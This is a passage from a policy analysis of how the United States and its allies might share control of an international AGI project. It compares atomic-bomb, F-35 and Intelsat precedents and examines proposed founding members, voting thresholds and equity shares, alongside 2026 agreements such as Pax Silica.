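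The promises about information were more limited. Arneson, a State Department adviser, quotes the terms in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange all information. Scientists would share fully with colleagues in the other country who worked on the same part of the project. The two countries would exchange information about the design and operation of large plants only under arrangements made case by case. Britain also gave up any claim to the commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair.

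In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further, agreeing at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat for military and commercial purposes unless both governments decided to end it. On paper, this protected Britain from being cut off once the bomb was ready.

In November 1945 Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, who had succeeded Roosevelt and Churchill, signed a memorandum with Canada's prime minister that called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon asked for help with the reactors it planned to build to make plutonium. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to information that would speed up its programme. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to help build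 a plutonium plant.

American officials had other reasons to hold back. They worried about building plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought that the United Nations Charter would require them to register any new agreement, and that the resulting publicity could harm talks on the international control of atomic energy. By the spring of 1946 the negotiations had stalled.

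Congress then made the break much harder to repair by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which tightly restricted what the government could share with any other country, including Britain. Roosevelt had made his promises in secret, and most legislators who voted for the act did not know about them. An American president can promise a partner access to technology, but Congress can forbid that access, and is more likely to do so if it had no part in the promise.

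Britain's one remaining source of leverage was uranium. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the two countries divided new supplies of ore equally. Britain's programme was small, so its stocks grew well beyond its needs while the American programme ran short. In late 1947 the United States reopened talks, mainly to get access to the British stockpile and a larger share of future ore from the Belgian Congo.

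The negotiations ended in January 1948 with an informal settlement known as the *modus vivendi*. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb. The United States began to receive most of the available uranium, and British stocks fell to what current operations required. In return, the two sides agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson acknowledged that the United States interpreted even this more narrowly than Britain wanted, because of the 1946 act. Britain had used its control of scarce uranium to get a negotiation, but it traded the uranium for promises that American law still limited.

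Britain built an atomic bomb on its own and tested it in 1952, then tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, that same year made Washington more eager to pool scientific effort with its allies. Congress amended the 1946 act in 1958, and that July the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that restored the exchange of information on nuclear weapons. Britain's own working weapons programme helped to reopen the exchange, which its wartime contribution had not kept open. An ally that gave up its own researchers and computing to join an AI project would risk being cut off as Britain was in 1946.

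### The F-35 partnership

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the US military and for other countries. Eight allies joined its development as partners at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. The most detailed account of the original terms is *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), an audit by GAO, the agency that investigates government spending for Congress.

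| Partner | Level | Payment towards development | Share of total | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | $2,056 million | 6.2% | 10 | Work on any F-35 aircraft |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 3.1% | 5 | Work on two of the three versions |
| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 2.4% | 3 | Work on one version and on the older F-16 |
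| Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | III | $100–175 million each | 0.3–0.5% each | 1 each | The joint development project only |

The partners together paid $4.5 billion, or 13.7% of the cost, and the United States paid the rest. Some partners also contributed in kind. Denmark, for instance, lent an F-16 for flight tests.

Only Britain's payment bought much influence over the aircraft. British staff helped set the requirements and decide when to trade performance for lower cost, and Britain had a role in choosing the main contractor. The smallest partners had no direct vote on requirements. Every partner sat on an executive committee that reviewed progress and spending, but the Pentagon controlled the money and ran the programme, so most partners were closer to being consulted than to co-governing.

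The levels were also negotiable. The Pentagon had wanted about $2.5 billion from Britain but settled for less, in exchange for concessions on the disposal of equipment and on sales to other countries. Because Britain signed first, the Pentagon then lowered its targets for the other partners in proportion. A first partner that bargains well can thus improve the terms for later partners.

Belfield writes that the F-35's initial research and development cost $400 billion, about as much as the giant computing cluster in his plan. That figure appears to include buying the aircraft. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) put development at $57.3 billion and procurement at $351.9 billion, excluding later upgrades. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reports a higher Pentagon estimate of $536.3 billion to develop and buy the American aircraft, and about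 $1.93 trillion over the programme's lifetime.

The correction weakens the F-35 as a precedent for sharing the cost of AI. Governments spread their purchases over decades and received aircraft for their money, whereas an AI project would need most of its money before it had a model to share. The $4.5 billion that the partners pooled in advance was also small by the standards of AI. Brookings expects five American companies to spend $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and the partners' contribution would cover less than three days of that spending.

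The partners had some protection against rising development costs. The expected cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion by 2003, and the agreements did not require the partners to pay any of the increase. But Washington could recover money later from an uncooperative partner by cutting that partner's share of the fees on sales to other countries or by leaving it out of the next phase. The partners had no protection against delays or a higher price for the finished aircraft. Britain, for example, was designing an aircraft carrier around fighters that it expected in about 2012. According to GAO (2025), the original development programme finished in March 2024, more than a decade late, and the acquisition cost was $250 billion above the first estimate.

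Earlier joint weapons programmes had often guaranteed each country work in proportion to its payment. The F-35 programme instead let companies from the partner countries compete for contracts, which the Pentagon hoped would keep costs down. Partners told GAO that political support at home could fade if their industries won too little work. Their companies also needed American export licences to see many of the technical details. The first phase required more than 400 licences and amendments, and officials expected the next to require over 1,000. One partner complained that some of its companies had missed the chance to bid because licences took too long.

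The State Department granted a broad licence for unclassified data in 2002, which eased part of the problem, but disputes over more sensitive technology continued. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Britain signed up for the production phase in December 2006, after disagreements earlier that year over how much technical cooperation it would receive. Slow licensing would be an early sign of trouble in an AI project too, because a partner can have a formal right to information and still wait months for permission to use it.

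Countries could buy the aircraft without joining as partners. Breaking Defense counts 19 foreign customers, of which at most eight were development partners. Japan, South Korea, Poland and Belgium all arranged to buy as ordinary export customers. Partners got earlier deliveries, a chance at contracts and some influence over the design. If an AI project sold access as widely, some governments might reasonably decide to wait and buy access instead of joining as partners.

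Countries that own F-35s still depend on Washington for support. According to GAO, the Pentagon's F-35 office was still overseeing support for partners' and customers' aircraft as well as American ones in 2026. The programme also shares spare parts among all users, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*. A country with a copy of a model's weights could be in a similar position if it relied on the project for updates and new chips.

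#### Turkey's removal

Turkey had contributed $175 million to developing the F-35, the most of any Level III partner, when it decided to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The United States considered it a security risk for one country to operate both, and suspended Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019. Turkey had already paid for some aircraft. GAO reported in 2020 that they were still in the United States and that the programme would store them until the Pentagon could certify that they would fit into the US Air Force's fleet. According to Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule* (2020), the American position was that Turkey could not buy or operate the F-35 unless it gave up the S-400.

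Turkey was removed from the programme even though its companies made 1,005 parts for the aircraft and were the only source of some of them. By December 2019 the programme had found new suppliers for every part, although about 15 parts were not yet being made fast enough. The Pentagon planned to stop ordering from Turkish companies after March 2020, but to keep accepting parts already on order for aircraft due for delivery through 2022. This avoided an immediate disruption and gave the new suppliers time to catch up. American officials thought the replacements might cost more.

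The United States thus accepted some cost and delay to remove a partner it no longer trusted. It kept taking Turkish parts for as long as it needed them, while withholding the aircraft Turkey had ordered. In an AI project, the United States could do much the same to a partner that depended on API access, and it could act faster because it could end that access at once.

### What carries over to AI

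| | Intelsat | Atomic bomb | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A committee with an American majority, which needed allied votes on fourteen matters | The United States, subject to British consent for use | The Pentagon, after consulting partners |
| What partners paid | 39% of an estimated $200 million | Research, scientists and, later, uranium | 13.7% of about $33 billion for development |
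| What they received | Part-ownership, satellite service and limited rights to inventions | Some wartime information, and little after 1946 | Aircraft, data, staff posts and the right to compete for work |
| What happened when interests diverged | Renegotiation, with the American vote capped at 40% | An American law ended most of the exchange for twelve years | Turkey lost its place and the aircraft it had paid for |

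Intelsat's partners paid the largest share and got the best terms, probably less because of their money than because the United States could not operate a global system without them. Other countries had to agree on radio frequencies and build or permit the ground stations, and the United States needed this cooperation for as long as the system operated. It could have paid for the satellites itself. In 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, as much as the treaty's whole estimate, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. In the bomb project, Britain's most valuable contribution was research that the Americans already had by 1945. The F-35 programme needs many buyers but can do without any one of them, and it continued after Turkey was removed.

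In an AI project, customers abroad and regular deliveries of new chips would give the United States a similar continuing reason to keep its promises, but a single payment or a group of researchers moving to America would not.

Three differences limit the comparison with Intelsat in particular, since that is the precedent most favourable to allies.

**Military value.** Satellites had military uses, but the armed forces could run separate systems for secret communications, and the United States could keep rocket technology out of the agreement. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellites. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate, because a model that can write commercial software may also find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. The nearest equivalent to sharing satellites but not rockets would be to give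 partners API access while the United States kept the weights. Forethought suggests that a project could limit membership to the Five Eyes countries, or give a few founding members full access to the technology and everyone else less. It also hopes that AI might help check that nobody uses a shared model for military purposes. Until someone demonstrates such a check, the United States is likely to treat the most capable models more like plutonium plants in 1946 than like the satellites it shared in 1964.

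When Congress set up COMSAT, it could decide who would own the satellite system before the system existed. AT&T had research and plans but no working global network, and the US government controlled the rockets. American AI companies already own the leading models and most of the chips that run them, so the government can't just offer allies a share of these assets. It would have to buy into the companies, hire them as contractors or persuade them to join. COMSAT is an example of persuading companies to join, since half of its shares went to telecommunications carriers that might otherwise have opposed it.

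If the project hires contractors, partners may also have trouble getting information from them. The Pentagon paid for the F-35's development, yet when the Navy tried to build a simulator for testing the aircraft, Lockheed Martin claimed some of the necessary data as its own intellectual property. GAO found that the dispute contributed to a three-year delay. Since even the US government can struggle to get data from its own contractor, a foreign partner's right to inspect an AI model may not work unless the contract with the developer sets out detailed terms.

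**Dependence on allies.** The United States didn't need its Intelsat partners' technology, but it relies on allied chipmaking, which should help allies get better terms for AI. Forethought adds that this reliance could also slow the talks, since allies with more to offer may hold out for longer. The other two projects suggest that supplies may give a partner only limited protection. Britain's uranium led the Americans to resume negotiations, but didn't restore the exchange of information that Britain wanted. Turkey's 1,005 parts made its exit from the programme gradual. Neither case closely matches ASML, which would be far harder to replace than a maker of aircraft parts. The uranium case is more worrying for allies, because Britain had something scarce that the Americans urgently wanted and still settled for little.

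The renegotiation that served Intelsat's members so well may also be harder to repeat in AI. It worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the allies' bargaining position. In AI the lead could grow instead, especially if the project's own models speed up further research. Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Allies would have more reason to worry, since they would have accepted weak terms at the start in return for later talks in which they had even less to offer. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, which helped whichever side preferred the existing terms. Allies in an AI project would be safer if the interim terms expired on a fixed date and they could then withdraw something the project still needed.

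## Choosing the members and the order in which they join

Forethought's proposed project would start with nine founding members and admit other countries later. Joining as a founder would be worth much more than making the same investment later, because founders would have rights that later members lacked. Major decisions would need the consent of two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes, and only founders would host the project's data centres. Countries that joined later could buy equity and advanced chips, vote, and share the profits, but under rules that others had already written.

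### A small first group or a wide one

The main argument for a small group is speed, which is also why American officials kept most countries out of the first Intelsat talks. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, nine countries would all ratify about 63% of the time, but 35 countries only about 17%. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds would differ, and drafters can let a treaty take effect once a few named countries have ratified. But a larger group would still have more demands to negotiate before anyone signed.

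Wide membership would do less to control AI than one might expect, because members must give up their own large training runs and few countries could attempt one. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. All other countries share the remaining 10%. China's membership would therefore do more to limit dangerous training than that of all other countries outside the United States combined.

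The better arguments for a wide group are that it is fairer and less likely to make enemies. A country with no stake in the project has little reason to protect the project's secrets, or to deny minerals or data centre sites to a rival. Forethought proposes offering equity and API access to non-members in good standing, to address these problems without enlarging the group.

The founders must also decide how long their first terms will last. Interim terms would make an agreement easier to reach, as they did for Intelsat. Forethought's draft treaty calls for definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first.

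This deadline looks too late to protect the weaker members. In one scenario that Forethought considers, leaders think AI algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. The interim terms would then cover the whole period in which oversight mattered most. Forethought's high bar for AGI would also delay the start of the five years, and an expert committee would settle any doubt about the date. A country that expects to lose influence should ask for talks to begin at an earlier point that is easier to measure, such as the first training run above an agreed amount of compute.

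### The nine founders

Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries as founders because they already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they have "hard power" over AI through the chip supply chain. All nine are also democracies. Forethought argues that few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so a group of them is less likely to misuse the project than any one leader acting alone.

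These criteria have some odd results. New Zealand qualifies as an intelligence partner although it has only a small part in the AI industry. France and India meet neither criterion, even though France has plentiful electricity and the AI developer Mistral.

The nine countries have fewer than a tenth of the world's people, and none of them is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Forethought concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that choosing them may be the only feasible way to get some international governance of AGI, and that the alternative is one nation deciding everything.

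That defence works if the alternative is an American government monopoly, but less well if the alternative is the present market. A country outside the group can now buy access from several competing companies or download an open-weight model. Under Forethought's plan, it would deal with a single supplier and would lose all AI-related trade if the members judged it was not in good standing. Such a country might reasonably prefer the present market, unless it thought competition between companies was the greater danger.

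Other governments could join after the founders, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion, though without votes. Under the draft, rejecting a country that was willing to invest and follow the rules would count as a major decision, so Washington would need at least five other founders to agree. China could therefore join against American wishes if four founders refused to exclude it. Forethought did not make China a founder because it presumed that Washington would object. For the same reason, an American negotiator would probably try to reverse the rule on rejections, so that newcomers needed the founders' approval.

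### Taiwan

Taiwan would qualify as an essential chip supplier because it is home to TSMC, but Forethought leaves it out in the hope of attracting China. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and opposes its membership of international bodies as a state. The draft treaty provides for inviting Taiwan later, as an "economic area" under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan already belongs to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, on that basis, alongside China.

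But this concession would deprive Taiwan of a founder's rights from the first day, while China could still stay out. The other allies would lose bargaining power too, because a joint threat to withhold chips needs Taiwan's support. With Taiwan outside the group, Washington could settle its chip supply with Taipei separately and then offer everyone else less. The allies' loss may be small, though, since Taiwan could hardly risk joining an embargo.

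The founders could instead hold one founding place open for a fixed period and give it to Taiwan if China had not accepted the limits on training by then. China would at least have to accept those limits in return for Taiwan's exclusion. However, Taipei would probably resent having its status used as a bargaining chip, and Beijing might treat the deadline as a threat and refuse to join.

The United States has found another solution in Pax Silica. Taiwan has not signed the coalition's founding declaration. It agreed a separate joint statement with Washington in January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The paper also reports that American officials have hinted Taiwan may sign later. Taiwan also sent a deputy minister to the June summit as a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, 2026). A similar side agreement could secure chips for an AI project, but Taiwan would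 then be a supplier with no vote.

### A convention once AI crosses a threshold

Forethought has also proposed a way to bring countries in without choosing a few partners in advance. Once AI crossed a capability threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties. In the philosopher William MacAskill's description of the plan in *Idea* (2026), technical benchmarks would define the threshold and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had reached it. The threshold must come before AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and before one country is so far ahead that it can ignore the others' threats. But it must also come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be near, and for AI to be useful to the negotiators.

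The plan's timing is an advantage because governments have little reason to make unusual concessions today but may make them when AGI is visibly close. A convention could also let many more countries help write the rules than a treaty among nine founders would.

One month is very short, though, given that Intelsat's founders needed two years to agree on a satellite network. Even if delegates finished their treaties in time, most legislatures could not ratify them before the pause ended. Countries that disliked the terms would have an incentive to stall until American development resumed, or to accept vague wording.

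If Chinese developers kept working, a one-month pause would also use up about a seventh of the average American lead over them. MacAskill gives a place in the plan to nations that verifiably pause their own development, but few countries besides China have any frontier development to pause. The president could stop American companies only if Congress passed a law in advance or the companies agreed. Forethought itself is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

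The two approaches could be combined. A small group could write a treaty now, and a later convention could open it to everyone else. Delegates would then spend the month on the terms of entry, which is more realistic than designing an institution from nothing. But many would object to the text because nine countries had written it for themselves.

### The partners Washington has chosen so far

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has brought other countries into several overlapping agreements on AI. None of these provides for building a frontier model or gives partners shared control of one, but they are the best evidence of which countries the administration wants to work with and what it asks of them. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the administration rejects global governance of AI and offers allies American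 technology, which it presents as a route to "real AI sovereignty".

#### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The first seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners signed around the June 2026 summit: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24, and more than 12 other countries took part in the summit as affiliates. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington technology think tank, lists 25 signatories by August.

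The coalition could grow this quickly because its non-binding declaration demands little. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), which announced the EU's signature, mentions better coordination and new opportunities for European business. Some observers expected a tougher arrangement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some of them called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

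Countries can also sign the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 had done by the end of the June summit. In it they favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists other promises, including joint research on energy and minerals, wider access to computing, and exploring joint exports of AI technology. A government can keep most of these promises by doing what it already planned.

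Members of the Pax Silica agreement have access to shared investment opportunities, AsiaOne reports, whereas signing the AI Opportunity Statement is symbolic.

Even the investment is uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, although the public notice listed the programme's total funding as $0. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found that it had produced few tangible results by the summer of 2026. He reports that critics call it unfocused and centred on the United States, and object to the absence of Canada and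 Mexico.

#### The letter about choosing sides

When Reuters reported on the State Department's draft letter in August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation, which 29 countries had agreed to establish in July. In the draft, addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, the department urged them to "choose deliberately" and described Pax Silica as a commitment that went beyond "a membership subscription". An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while supporting a Chinese initiative to advance another.

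A demand for exclusive membership makes sense when members share secrets or scarce technology. Pax Silica's members share little of either, so under the letter they would give up a relationship with China in return for access to investments that have hardly begun. Some might drop the American offer instead. But according to the same Reuters report, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models, which would make a relationship with China less attractive.

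#### The Kyoto Vision

Seven weeks after that report, Kazakhstan was among the 17 countries that endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on AI in science. Washington was evidently still willing to work with Kazakhstan on some subjects, whatever happened to the letter. The IANS list includes Bulgaria, Cyprus and Indonesia but not India or France. The signatories also promised to support young researchers more and to try new ways of funding research, such as prizes and rapid grants. Access to AI tools for researchers could be a useful benefit in a joint project, but the declaration gives no country a right to any particular model.

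#### The San Francisco Declaration

The newest agreement is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Its first signatories were ten members of Pax Silica: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that the signatories intend to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge and equipment needed to make it, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications. The governments also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology resilience.

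The declaration comes closer than the earlier texts to the cooperation an AI project would need, because the project's members would have to protect chips and models from theft. But it creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls, according to iFeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. The report also says that some EU members worried that Washington's broad rules could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

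Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign within days. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine partners. It attacked the group as an "exclusive small circle".

#### How the lists compare with Forethought's

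Several likely partners have also made commitments without the US government. On 9 November, nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. They promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, faster sharing of information about incidents and compliance with "rigorous safety standards". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, but the US government did not.

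The table shows where Forethought's nine proposed founders stand in the three declarations of autumn 2026.

| Proposed founder | Kyoto Vision | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | Due to sign |
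| Netherlands | No | Yes | Due to sign |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | No |
| Canada | No | Yes | No |

Five of the nine were among the first ten signatories in San Francisco. The other five signatories were India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None belongs to Five Eyes, and Forethought counts none of them as essential to chipmaking. The United States seems to value other contributions. Bean names Temasek and Mubadala, state-owned investors from Singapore and the Emirates, as possible sources of money for Pax Silica. India offers engineers and a very large market.

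Canada is the clearest difference in the other direction, because it belongs to Five Eyes and has well-known AI researchers but signed only the Paris text. Its absence suggests that an old intelligence partnership would not guarantee a place in an AI project. It does not prove that Washington would refuse Canada a place, since governments may stay out of a declaration for their own reasons.

If Washington chose founders for an AI project in the same way, the group would be richer and more geographically spread out than Forethought's. But this choice of members would undermine part of Forethought's case for a coalition, which is that elected governments would insist on checks against the abuse of power. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies. Their rulers might still want protection against American domination, but they would have less interest in rules that stopped a government from using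 AI against its own citizens.

### Signs of a badly chosen group

**Members with nothing at stake.** A country that has contributed nothing loses little by breaking the rules, and it may trade its vote for a favour elsewhere. Pax Silica grew from 7 signatories to 25 in eight months, much faster than its projects did. This does little harm in a coalition that takes no binding decisions. It could matter a great deal in Forethought's project, where each founder counts equally towards the required two thirds, however little it has invested, so any four founders could block a major decision. A useful check is to ask what each member would forfeit if it left tomorrow, in money paid, chips delivered or training runs given up. If several founders would forfeit nothing, the group is too large or its entry terms are too weak.

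Some governments may be unable to deliver what they signed. The Philippines has agreed to host a large industrial hub under Pax Silica, on a site the size of about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people have protested and that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the plan. Opponents say the hub would strain scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous people. An AI project that relied on a single site in such a country could lose it at the next election. Lawsuits and delayed permits would probably be the first warning.

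The risk from a member that also joins a rival organisation depends on what the member receives from the project. A government that only buys API access could belong to a Chinese organisation without putting the project at much risk, since the provider can cut it off. A founder that held part of the model weights would put it at much greater risk. The draft letter would apply the strictest rule to everyone, which would drive away customers and mineral suppliers to solve a problem that mainly concerns the inner group. The project should worry when a member with access to secrets starts joint research with a rival's laboratories or refuses to explain what it has promised the rival.

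**An essential supplier may be left out.** Founders can test for this by listing every input the project can't replace within a year or two and checking that a member or a binding contract covers each one. Forethought's list fails this test without a separate agreement for Taiwan. Pax Silica had the same problem with the Netherlands for its first six months. The danger is greatest when the outsider knows how much the project needs it. If Washington begins to offer Taiwan better access to models than some founders receive, those founders will have good reason to question the value of their membership.

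## Dividing votes and vetoes

The value of a founding place depends largely on how the project counts votes. Governments that run a project together can require everyone to agree, give each country one vote, weight votes by each country's funding or use, or let one country decide after hearing the others. Forethought's plan uses weighted votes, while Belfield expects the United States to consult its partners and then decide.

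### Four ways to decide

Consensus protects weak members best, because nobody can impose anything on them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey that relied partly on language models, also finds that states readily join consensus-based bodies and tend to comply with what they have agreed. Small organisations and those that deal with security are more likely than others to require unanimity. An AI project with nine founders would be small and deal with security, but it would also need to act quickly. If each of the eight other founders independently had an 80% chance of supporting an American proposal, all eight would support it only 17% of the time, but at least five would support it 94% of the time.

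Giving each country one vote makes decisions easier, since a bare majority is enough. But among nine founders, five governments that each contributed a few per cent of the investment could overrule the one that had paid more than half. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, because the other members would not accept weighted voting.

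The Board of Peace, an international body that President Trump launched in January 2026, gives each member state one vote. But under its charter, which appears in The Times of Israel's *Peace requires departing from institutions that too often failed*, majority decisions are "subject to the approval of the Chairman". JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) points out that the charter names Trump as chairman rather than whoever is US president, so he could keep the post after leaving office. He can veto the executive board's decisions, and no amendment can pass without his confirmation. Members can overrule him only if he tries to remove a member, and doing so takes a two-thirds majority. Members can't buy extra votes, but countries that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year are exempt from the three-year limit on membership, according to CTV News' *What is Trump's Board of Peace*.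 If Washington offers an ally an equal vote in an AI project, the ally should check whether someone else has to approve the result.

Weighted voting is the usual way to get a powerful country to join. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), about 5% of the votes are divided equally among all members, and the rest follow a formula based mainly on the size of each economy. But weighted voting makes small members easier to exploit, and they comply less. US allies still accept small shares in some institutions. Britain has around 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Netherlands around 1%. Forethought concedes that governments may accept this more readily in a bank than elsewhere.

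Belfield thinks all these methods risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. That is a fair objection to the first two, but a weighted system can prevent the United States from being outvoted by giving it more than half the votes. The partners then have to worry that their own votes will never change anything.

Consultation avoids both problems by giving partners no votes. Partners can still object or withdraw, which Belfield calls "voice" and "exit", terms he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. He also expects consultation to improve decisions. Officials who have to explain a risky step to several governments must first gather evidence for it, whereas a few people at the top of a secret national project can decide on little evidence and order subordinates to act.

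This second argument is stronger than the one about exit, which becomes much weaker once the partners' money is spent. But it depends on partners hearing about a decision early enough to examine the evidence and organise opposition, which a government cannot do if it learns of a deployment the day before. Consulted partners should therefore ask for a minimum notice period, the test results, and a written answer to their objections. Washington could easily grant all three, so a refusal would be an early sign that consultation will be a formality.

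*Voting Rules in International Organizations* finds every major voting system unsatisfactory, because it is hard to both allow efficient decisions and protect members' legitimate interests. It suggests quadratic voting, in which a member buys votes at a total price proportional to the square of the number it casts. A small country could then influence the few matters it cared about most. The paper concedes that this may be too new or unusual to adopt. A more familiar solution is to use different rules for different subjects, as Forethought proposes.

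### The decisions that need wider consent

In Forethought's plan, the United States can settle ordinary matters alone, but major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. The main proposal gives three examples of major decisions, while the draft treaty lists nine. It has no rule for what happens when a vote fails, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference.

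| Major decision | Likely result if the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Which company develops AGI | No contract, or the existing developer continues |
| Limits on the values and loyalties that developers train into the AI | Developers work under the old limits, or none |
| When to deploy a model | The model stays undeployed |
| Whether to pass intellectual property to private companies | The project keeps it |
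| When to release a model's weights | The weights stay secret |
| Whether to exclude a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules | The country joins |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | Unclear |
| Amendments to the treaty | The treaty stays as it is |
| Enforcement of the project's agreements | The breach goes unpunished |

Blocking a decision is fairly safe when it keeps a dangerous model off the market, but much less safe when members can't agree on limits to the AI's values, because developers might then carry on without any. Drafters should state what happens if members can't agree on each type of decision. For example, the founders could forbid training until they had agreed on the first set of limits.

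Partners would most need the enforcement rule against the United States, the project's largest member, but they could not invoke it without American votes. If all 100 points of equity carried votes, everyone else would hold 48 in total, well short of the two thirds required. This is one reason Forethought adds physical safeguards.

Several important choices aren't on the list, including the budget, the start of a training run, and the timing and price of equity sales. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. A developer could use a new model inside the project to speed up AI research for months before any customer saw it. If that doesn't count as deployment, the United States could start an intelligence explosion by an ordinary majority. The treaty also calls for a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safety measures a developer must have in place before it builds more capable models. A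 supermajority has to approve the policy. Partners could close this gap by having the policy cover internal use.

### Counting the votes

Forethought divides the equity into 100 points and generally makes votes proportional to equity. The United States gets 52 points, and the other eight founders share 15. Another 10 go to countries in good standing, with half split equally and half split by population. The remaining 23 are sold in stages to later members, including companies, which get no votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* defends the American majority on the assumption that the United States would not accept less influence.

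Whether the United States can reach two thirds alone depends on how many of the other points carry votes.

| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of all 100 points | 100 | 52.0% | 14.67 |
| Everyone except the holders of the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries that have bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |

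In the first case, the other eight founders together have just enough votes to help the United States reach the threshold. If they hold equal shares of 1.875 points, seven of them can supply only 13.1, so all eight would have to agree unless other countries lent support. Any founder with more than a third of a point could prevent the United States from reaching the threshold with the founders' votes alone. If the eight divided their points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have only about 0.2 points and would be the only founder whose vote the United States didn't need.

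In the second case, companies have bought all 23 points and the United States passes the test without any allies. The same thing happens on the project's first day if unsold points carry no votes. As with Intelsat, the United States could then make the most important decisions before its partners had much influence, including choosing the developer and setting the first limits on the AI's values.

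The plan is unclear about whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. The general rule ties votes to equity and makes an exception only for companies, which suggests that these points do carry votes. But the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive and countries in good standing do not. Seats on the board of governors go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Half of the 10 points would be divided equally among some 190 countries, giving each less than 0.03 points. The other half, weighted by population, would bring few countries besides India and China close to 1%. It is also doubtful whether equity that a country receives without paying counts as investment.

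If those points carry no votes either, only the founders vote and the United States has 77.6%.

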